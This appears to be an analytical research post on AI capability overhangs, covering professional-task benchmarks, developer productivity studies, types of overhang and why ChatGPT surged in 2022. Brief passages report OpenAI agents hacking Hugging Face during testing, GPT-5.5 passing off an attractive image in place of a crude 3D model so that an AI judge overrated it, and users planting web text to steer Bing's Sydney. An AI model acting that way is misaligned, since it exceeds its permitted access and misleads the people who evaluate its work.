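OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on work from 44 occupations, going well beyond software. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks involve producing things such as sales quotes, spreadsheets, slides and legal documents, and take an expert about seven hours on average. For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's product with the human one without knowing which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the human expert 47.6% of the time.

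As of February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score, 74%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI used a similar figure, about 70% for GPT-5.2, to argue that customers who had never tried some of its tools were leaving ability unused.

The saving is much smaller than the win rate suggests, because somebody has to find out which results are good. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how long a task takes if an expert has the model try it once, checks the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough:

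expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the time to check, *w* the share of results that are good enough and *H* the time the expert needs alone. On average *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 produced its results 90 times as fast as an expert, or in about four and a half minutes, and 39% of them were good enough. The expected time is then 360 minutes, so the expert works only 1.12 times as fast as before. An expert who keeps asking the model for a new version until one is acceptable works 1.39 times as fast.

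A single try with the model saves time only if *w* exceeds (*M* + *R*)/*H*, which is 28% here. The older GPT-4o had a *w* of 12.5%, so it would have slowed the expert down. People who tried it for such work in 2024 and gave up were right to do so, even if it did well on other tests.

This calculation is biased against the model in some ways. It counts the time spent checking the model's work but assumes that nobody checks the expert's, and experts would probably get faster at checking with practice. But it also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes. When other experts rated the GPT-5 results that had lost to a human, they called about 3% of them catastrophic, for example because they contained a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. That is roughly one in 55 of all the model's results.

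The tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs. In a variation of the test, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find a number. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what it needed. Employees routinely work this out from experience that nobody has written down. Brand and Burnham similarly noted that the tasks include no conversation with a client or manager. They expected high scores to mean that professionals would delegate more single tasks, not that a model could replace them.

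Scores can also understate what a model can already do. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points with a general prompt to check its documents for formatting errors.

Similar models did much worse in a second test. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for paying clients. They include 3D models, architectural plans, animations, audio and data analysis. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compared each AI system's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025 the best system, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%). Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of all the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36%, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and corrupted files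 in 18%.

The score then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026) dated these results to July and reported 16.1% for Fable 5. The two Fable 5 figures differ because evaluators had at first judged only 218 of the 240 projects, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

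Some of the rise came from better elicitation. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, each system had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised its work until it improved. But a system with more time and software than the first ones reached only about 4% in early 2026, so better models probably account for much of the later gain.

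Even where the ability exists, a client may lose nothing by leaving it unused, because successful results may not be worth what they cost. The evaluators allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project. If every attempt had used the full amount, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers. The true cost is lower, since most attempts stopped before reaching the limit, but a client would also have to sort through about five failures for every success.

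Evaluators need some skill to notice the failures. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. Benchmarks that rely on AI judges may therefore overstate ability most for the newest models.

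Success on the index did not fall as projects got longer, so METR's horizons can't be converted into a success rate for this kind of work. The newest models still fail more than half of Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a set of 122 long professional tasks with checkable results. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a pass rate of 45.9%, and GPT-6 Astra passes 42.6%. How much ability people leave unused depends heavily on whether their jobs resemble GDPval's reports and spreadsheets or the freelancers' animations.

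### Developers at work

Studies of people using AI in their own jobs include the effects of checking, missing context and mistakes. Most are about programmers, whose work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) summarises earlier results: controlled experiments on isolated tasks found that programmers worked 21 to 56% faster with AI, a public-sector study found no significant change, and METR's field study found that experienced developers were 19% slower with AI.

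METR ran that study as a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%.

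The result fits METR's description of its horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of about an hour was measured against people new to a project, and these developers knew their projects better than almost anyone. For them, the apparent use gap mostly did not exist. The trial also weakens evidence based on asking people how much time AI saves them, including the survey behind OpenAI's claims, because these developers were wrong even about whether AI saved them time.

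METR began a second trial in August 2025 and published results in February 2026. Developers from the original group were now about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. Between 30 and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helps a lot with those tasks, so the trial probably underestimated the gain. A slowdown had become hard to believe within a year, but METR could no longer reliably measure the size of the speed-up.

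He and colleagues followed one software company for much longer, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which coworkers normally review before accepting. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools, which rules out limited access, a common explanation for low use.

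By April 2026 the average developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. Part of that increase would have happened anyway, so He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change in colleagues' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two more cautious methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet started using AI, gave 1.14 and 1.18, neither clearly different from no effect. He et al. argue that these methods miss gains that grow with experience.

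Very little happened when the goal was announced. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and then kept rising, to about twice the earlier level after nine months. The gain could have come from people learning to use an ability the models already had, but it could equally have come from abilities that were new in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which came out during the same months. He and colleagues looked for a step in output after each release to separate the two. They found steps, but an invented release date in August 2025 produced one just as large, so the steps may only reflect the general rise. Their data can't show how much of the gain came from practice and how much from better models.

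The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure was not statistically significant. The newer repositories also use more modern programming languages, so age may not be the cause. But the pattern agrees with METR's first trial, in which developers worked on large, mature projects. Old code often depends on unrecorded decisions that a model can't look up.

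Human review did not keep up with the extra work. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from 39 to 21%. Automated AI review rose from 19 to 84%. Developers did not have to undo changes more often, which suggests that quality didn't collapse, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects. If the missing reviews were unnecessary, they had been holding developers back, but if they were useful, part of the gain will be lost to fixing the code later.

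More code may not mean more useful software either. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only about 30%, without a corresponding rise in downloads. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and release it, and AI may be bad at those steps or companies may not have reorganised them. Limited demand may also explain the downloads, since users need only so many new programs. A company that measured its use gap by lines of code would conclude that the gap was almost closed, even though its value gap remained wide.

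### Missing and waiting

People use AI less than tests suggest they could for many reasons. Sometimes the ability is missing and only a better model or better elicitation will help, but in other cases the ability is there and people or organisations have to change before they can use it.

| Reason for low use | Is the ability there? | A test that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Results are too unreliable | Missing | Experts compare the model's work with their colleagues' on the firm's own tasks, without knowing whose is whose |
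| The model loses track of a long project, or lacks background nobody wrote down | Mostly missing | Give it the same task with and without the background |
| Nobody has tested this kind of task | Unknown | Try a random sample of tasks people now do themselves |
| Habit, or not knowing what the model can do | Waiting | Train a random half of the staff and see whether use stays higher |
| No access to files or systems, or no permission | Waiting | Grant access to some teams and compare them with the rest |
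| Nobody knows who is liable for errors | Waiting | Have the firm or an insurer accept responsibility, and watch use |
| Work still organised around people | Waiting | Let some teams redesign their process while others only get the tool |
| Checking takes too long | Both | Vary the model and the checking method separately |

A benchmark alone cannot show whether an ability is missing or unused, because it leaves out the permissions, the liability and most of the background involved in real use. It can also overstate or understate ability, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The tests in the table change one thing and hold the others fixed. If use and results improve when only the model changes, the ability was missing. If they improve when only the users' training or permissions change, the ability was already there but unused.

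A company could apply this to the question that He and colleagues left open. It would keep a random group of developers on an older model for six months while they gain experience, and give the others each new model as it appears. The first group's improvement would measure the effect of practice, and the difference between the groups would measure the effect of better models. The experiment would be hard to run because it withholds a better tool from people who want it, and METR's second trial shows that they may refuse to cooperate.

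Records of why an agent's work stops are easier to collect. In the sessions that Anthropic studied, Claude stopped in 12% of cases to ask for missing passwords or access and in 11% to get approval. Those stops suggest unused ability, at least if the model would have done the next step correctly. When users interrupt to supply missing context, that looks more like a missing ability, although a company could reduce these interruptions by writing more down. The shares are approximate because Claude did the classifying.

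Some of the other reasons can also reflect either a lack of ability or a barrier to using it. A model that can't find a contract's background may only need access to the right folder, but if it can already read that folder, it lacks an ability. Liability can reflect doubts about quality as well as unsettled law, because an insurer will charge more to cover a model that makes more mistakes.

Checking costs are the clearest mixed case. Applying the GDPval formula to different conditions, with one try per task, separates their two parts:

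| Conditions | Results good enough | Minutes to check | Expert's speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, as measured | 39% | 109 | 1.12 |
| Same model, checking twice as fast | 39% | 55 | 1.3 |
| Better model, same checking | 74% | 109 | 1.85 |
| Better model and faster checking | 74% | 55 | 2.5 |
| Perfect model, same checking | 100% | 109 | 3.6 |
| Perfect model, no checking | 100% | 0 | 90 |

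(The 74% counts ties as good enough, and the model's working time is the same throughout.) With GPT-5, better checking tools help a little, but the expert still has to redo three tasks in five, so most of the unused speed depends on an ability the model lacks. With a perfect model, checking would be unnecessary, but an expert who didn't know the model was perfect, or whose profession required a signature, would still spend 109 minutes on each task. Checking alone would then leave a 25-fold speedup unused. As models improve, checking therefore becomes less a result of missing ability and more a reason that existing ability goes unused. A firm can't tell how far this shift has gone without measuring how often its checks still find errors.

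## What each meaning implies about a sudden jump

Tests can show that people are leaving ability unused, but not whether that ability will come into use gradually or all at once. That depends on who can release it and how many steps they must take first.

| | Stock or delay | Who can release it | What limits the speed | Which curve would jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware overhang | Chips that could run many copies of a new system | Anyone with the system's weights and enough chips | Memory, electric power, and the work the chips already do | Number of copies |
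| Training overhang | Money and chips that could go into a much larger run | A few developers and their investors | Willingness to spend, engineering, and weeks or months of training | Ability |
| Elicitation gap | Ability that a model has but nobody has shown | Anyone who has access to the model and finds a better method | Finding the method, since copying it is quick | Ability, as far as people know it |
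| Use gap | Shown ability that people leave unused | Users and their employers | Habits, permissions, liability and checking | Use, with effect following later |
| Release gap | A finished model that the public can't use | The developer | Safeguards, and chips to serve customers | The ability people can get, then use |
| Diffusion lag | A delay in reaching a given level of use | No single person or firm | The slowest step in adoption | Use, if the lag shortens |

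How suddenly a gap can close depends a lot on how many people have to act. A developer can end a release gap with one decision. A use gap closes only as millions of people and firms decide to change what they do. They act at different times, so total use usually rises smoothly even if each firm changes abruptly, though it can rise faster when one event prompts many of them to act at once.

Some people use the word in other senses, which would need their own rows. A commenter below *Taboo "compute overhang"* listed seven uses, including the possibility that a couple of hackers in a garage make a breakthrough. If that were possible, almost anybody could cause a jump, and a government that watched only the largest data centres would get no warning. Watching those data centres works much better against a training overhang, because only a few companies can use it.

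### "The overhang is large, so a jump is coming"

This argument works best for a release gap. A developer that has finished a stronger model can start selling it at any time, and the capability available to customers jumps that day. The argument also works for a hardware overhang once the software exists, since the cluster that trained a model can often run hundreds of thousands of copies immediately. But a large stock of chips doesn't make the software arrive any sooner.

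The size of a training overhang is also a poor guide to timing. Jones was right in 2020 that large companies could afford much bigger training runs, but they took years to pay for them. With an elicitation gap, even the size is unknown. A jump could come without warning when someone publishes a new method, as happened on some tests with chain-of-thought prompting.

A large use gap does not imply a sudden jump. If ability doubles every four months and use lags by a constant twelve months, people always use an eighth of the available ability. The gap stays large, but use never rises faster than ability. We should expect a large use gap with any technology that is improving quickly.

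The journalist who introduced "capability overhang" to a general audience in December 2022 predicted that things would move quickly in 2023 because the overhang was large. The prediction was right about how many people would try a chatbot, but nearly three years later, only about 10% of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services.

### How far use can jump when a lag closes

A use gap can produce a jump if the lag shortens. By the earlier formula, if the lag falls from *L*₀ to *L*₁ over *m* months and ability doubles every *d* months, use grows by a factor of

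2^((*m* + *L*₀ − *L*₁)/*d*).

Each month cut from the lag therefore adds as much growth as a month of ordinary progress. Starting from a lag of twelve months, use grows over three months by these factors:

| Lag at the end of the three months | Ability doubles every 4 months | Ability doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (no change) | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 9 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 4.8 | 2.4 |
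| None | 13.5 | 4.4 |

If ability doubles every four months and the lag halves over three months, use rises about 4.8 times in that period, compared with 1.7 times on trend. That is nine months of ordinary growth in three, which counts as a jump. If the lag disappears completely, use rises 13.5 times. Ordinary growth accounts for a factor of 1.7 and catching up for the remaining factor of 8, which is the most catching up can contribute because the lag can't fall below zero. This gain happens only once, and afterwards use can grow only as fast as ability.

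A hardware overhang has no such ceiling. In the earlier example, software that arrived twenty years late could run as 10,000 copies at once on a budget that would have paid for only one at the start. People who expect a sudden change because AI is under-used are therefore predicting a much smaller change than Sandberg had in mind in 2010, even if they also call it an "overhang".

The ceiling of 8 depends on the estimate of the lag. If the true lag were 24 months, closing it could multiply use by 64. The ceiling also applies only to how demanding people's tasks are, not to the number of users.

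Cases in which a lag halved in three months are hard to find. The railroads took years, and even an overnight upgrade to a chatbot shortens the lag only for people who then give it harder work. Altman has suggested that faster change is possible. He told Connie Loizos in January 2023 that Covid had shown that society can adapt to massive changes faster than he would have thought (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*). But the pandemic left many organisations no choice, and few are under that kind of pressure to use AI.

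### "Diffusion is slow, so no jump is coming"

This argument is sound for effects that need wide adoption. AI can't cause a surge in national productivity while most firms use it for little of their work, and it can't change employment across a whole industry unless most of the industry uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about effects of this kind.

The argument fails for a training overhang, because a developer can train a much more capable model even if customers haven't caught up with the last one. It also fails for effects that need only a few users. A company that uses its own model for AI research has almost no diffusion lag, because its staff get new systems first, as Anthropic's engineers did with Claude Code, and need no sales contract or outside security review.

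Hacking doesn't depend on wide adoption either. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during testing, when no customer was using them. Slow diffusion can even make such an attack worse, because a single early adopter can attack anyone who is slow to put defences in place. Suppose 1,000 hospitals run the same program and a model finds a weakness in it. If 900 of them fix it within a month, an attacker can still choose among the other 100.

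Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that these uses have limits too. Researchers with an excellent AI assistant still have to wait for computing time and for experiments to finish, and someone planning a biological attack would still need materials and laboratory skills. Those limits may well prevent a jump. But they have nothing to do with how quickly hospitals and law firms adopt new products, so the history of hybrid corn and electric motors is not evidence about them.

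### "Deploy early to shrink the overhang"

Altman made a version of this argument in the interview with Loizos. He wanted people, institutions and policymakers to become familiar with AI early and gradually, "rather than drop a super powerful AGI in the world all at once". Early release closes a release gap by definition. It should also shrink the elicitation gap, since a million users will try things that a company's own testers didn't think of.

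Its effect on the use gap is weaker. By Altman's account, GPT-3 had been public for almost three years, and available for about two and a half through the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. He thought the step from there to ChatGPT should have been predictable, but it astonished people, and he admitted he had misjudged this. Few people had formed an impression of a model they could reach only through other companies' software. Releasing models earlier also shortens the lag only slightly if users still take as long to adapt. If every model came out two months sooner, a lag of twelve months would become ten, and the ratio of ability to use would fall from 8 to about 5.7.

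Early release shrinks a training overhang by persuading investors to pay for larger runs sooner, which some people don't want. This was part of a dispute in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is fine-tuning in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Christiano had worked on it at OpenAI. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that RLHF had made ChatGPT a success and had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. According to Fortune (2023), a $10 billion investment by Microsoft that winter put OpenAI on course for a $29 billion valuation.

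Christiano at first called Habryka's figure unreasonable, but the two came closer once Habryka explained that he was comparing it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano later guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought the release had brought it forward by 8 to 16 weeks. Both figures are guesses, but they suggest that the launch of even the most popular AI product changed the arrival of advanced AI by a few months at most.

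Gradual release does not reduce a hardware overhang. A successful product leads companies to buy more chips to run it, and they can later switch those chips to a better system. Popular early products therefore increase the number of copies of a powerful AI that could start work on its first day. In January 2023, Altman recommended gradual release so that people could get used to AI. In February he preferred short timelines because they would mean "less of a compute overhang". A reader who treats these statements as one argument may conclude that releasing ChatGPT reduced the compute overhang, but the release gave companies a reason to buy more computing power.

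### "A pause enlarges the overhang"

Christiano's post applies this argument to two kinds of overhang. Responding to people who thought researchers should have avoided RLHF because it made AI more useful and so sped up its development, he wrote that avoiding it would introduce "an important overhang". People would underestimate AI systems for longer, and change would be "faster and more abrupt" once they realised their mistake. Similarly, he wrote, anyone who slowed the growth of training runs could expect "faster scaling later from a lower initial amount of spending".

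The first overhang consists of abilities that people haven't noticed, and the second of money that developers haven't spent. The first can add to the second, because investors who underestimate today's models won't pay for much larger ones. Christiano reasonably argues that neglecting RLHF would have increased both. A pause in training is different, because people can keep studying and using the models they already have.

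A one-year cap on the size of training runs shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose, as in the earlier discussion of a pause, that the chips available for the largest run quadruple during the year, while ability grows at a little under half its usual speed. Suppose also that ability normally doubles every four months and that use lags ability by twelve months.

| Months since the cap began | Chips available, compared with the largest run allowed | Ability, compared with use |
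|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 4 | 2.5 |

The training overhang grows fourfold, while the use gap falls to less than a third of its original size. The use gap shrinks even if adoption doesn't speed up, because people are still catching up with the rapid progress of the year before the cap while new progress has slowed. The argument that a pause enlarges the overhang therefore holds for training, provided that chips keep accumulating and developers can quickly use them. It also holds for a hardware overhang, since whatever system follows the pause will have more chips to run on. It fails for use.

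The use gap opens again when the cap ends. In the earlier example, the developer immediately starts a run four times larger and is back on trend three months later. Ability is then about 13.5 times what it was when the cap began. If users are still twelve months behind, they have reached only the level of the cap's third month, about 1.3 times the starting level. The ratio of ability to use is nearly 11, larger than before the cap.

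That is probably too high, because people have more reason to hurry when a much better model appears, as in the alternative model of Nelson and Phelps. Still, firms that welcome a slowdown as a chance to catch up may be further behind a few months after it ends. Their gains would last only if they used the time to shorten the lag, for example by connecting their old databases or settling who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes.

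### "Use has surged, so ability must have surged"

When people don't use a product because it can't yet do what they need, a surge in use is good evidence that the product has improved. Coding agents were probably adopted rapidly in 2025 and 2026 partly for this reason, since the models were getting much better at long programming tasks over the same period. The inference fails when people start using an ability that was already there, and ChatGPT is the best-known example.

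OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here’s where it came from* (2023) cites estimates that it had 100 million users in January 2023. Many people concluded that OpenAI must have made a great technical advance. In Forbes' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Talks ChatGPT* (February 2023), Altman complained that they "just don't believe us, and they assume this must be GPT-4". He said that the base model had been in the API for "like 10 months, or whatever". He thought a little fine-tuning and the right way for people to interact with the model had made the difference.

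His date is roughly consistent with the other accounts. In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had fine-tuned ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 series model that finished training in early 2022. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment team, said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that the same basic models had been on the API for almost a year.

The earlier calculation gives a limit on how much more demanding people's use of a model can become when a lag closes. If ability was doubling about every seven months, as METR's older estimate suggests, completely closing a ten-month lag would have made that use about 2.7 times as demanding. The surge after November 2022 was in the number of users, which can grow a thousandfold without any change in the model or the difficulty of the tasks, so the calculation does not rule out a ten-month delay as its cause.

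### What chat training added

OpenAI changed several things at once. It trained the model for conversation, put it on a website that anyone could use without programming, and made it free. The training brought out abilities the model already had, while the website and the price affected how much people used it.

The training had two stages. First, people wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. The second stage was RLHF. OpenAI had used nearly the same method for InstructGPT, which it released in January 2022. OpenAI wrote about InstructGPT that one way to think of the process is that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompts alone. This process used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training, so it had little capacity to teach the model anything new.

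Unlocking them made a large difference. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* that GPT-3, which lacked such training, often gave no usable answer when they removed the word "Answer" from the end of their prompts. But developers could already buy a model with this improvement at the beginning of 2022, so the improvement can't explain what changed in November.

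The later training did much less for test scores. Ye and colleagues compared six models on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language tasks, such as finding names in a text or judging whether one sentence follows from another. Adding RLHF to a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had already fine-tuned left its results about the same on most tasks and made them worse on two. The chat model performed about as well as the RLHF model on most tasks and worse on three, possibly because it was smaller. The comparison is rough because they tested some of the models on only 100 or 1,000 examples per dataset. They also used the chat model sold to developers in early 2023, which may have differed from the one first released to the public.

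John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI who worked on ChatGPT, said much the same to Heaven. On standard benchmarks the models "don't actually differ substantially", but ChatGPT was easier to use and better at inferring what people wanted. His colleague Liam Fedus said that adding conversations to the training data had a big positive effect. Benchmark scores could barely change despite that effect, because none of Ye and colleagues' tasks measures whether a model asks a sensible follow-up question or understands a correction. Chat training evidently elicited some ability that the benchmarks missed.

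### What the interface and free access added

Altman told Loizos that he had expected someone else to build a chatbot on the API. He said OpenAI had kept telling people that dialogue was the best way to use the models, but "people wouldn't quite do it". That describes a use gap, because developers were ignoring an ability they could buy. But a commenter below the transcript pointed out that OpenAI's rules had long forbidden most of the interesting uses of chatbots. To that extent, OpenAI was withholding the ability from its customers, so the gap was partly a release gap.

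Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how much credit the training deserved. Habryka thought it was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that it had solved the biggest problem of earlier chatbots, their tendency to say controversial things. Christiano answered that models had become significantly more capable between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had designed it for ordinary users and made it easy to reach, and because people had not realised how good language models had become. He also thought a model trained only on good example conversations would have done about as well.

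A few weeks later Habryka pointed to a possible test. Microsoft had added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, and the chatbot, known as Sydney, soon became notorious for its aggressive replies. Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka called the result "economically unviable". If Gwern was right, the episode suggests that a chatbot needs RLHF before a large company can safely offer it to the public. But OpenAI described the model behind Bing as a newer one that Microsoft had customised. Sydney could also read web pages, and some users planted text online to influence it. Because of these differences, the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

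Another commenter objected, fairly, that average benchmark scores on ordinary questions are a poor guide to how a model behaves when thousands of people are trying to make it say something outrageous. A public product has to withstand that, while a model on the API mostly didn't have to.

OpenAI could have separated the effects of access and chat training by giving a random half of its first visitors the older InstructGPT model on the same free website. If those people had come back as often as the others, the website and the price would explain nearly all of ChatGPT's popularity. Without such an experiment, the most likely explanation is that so many people tried ChatGPT in two months because it was free and easy to access, and that chat training helped to keep them. Neither effect requires a leap in ability in November 2022. The large gains that Christiano described came in the two years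 before the release, when most of the public wasn't using these models.
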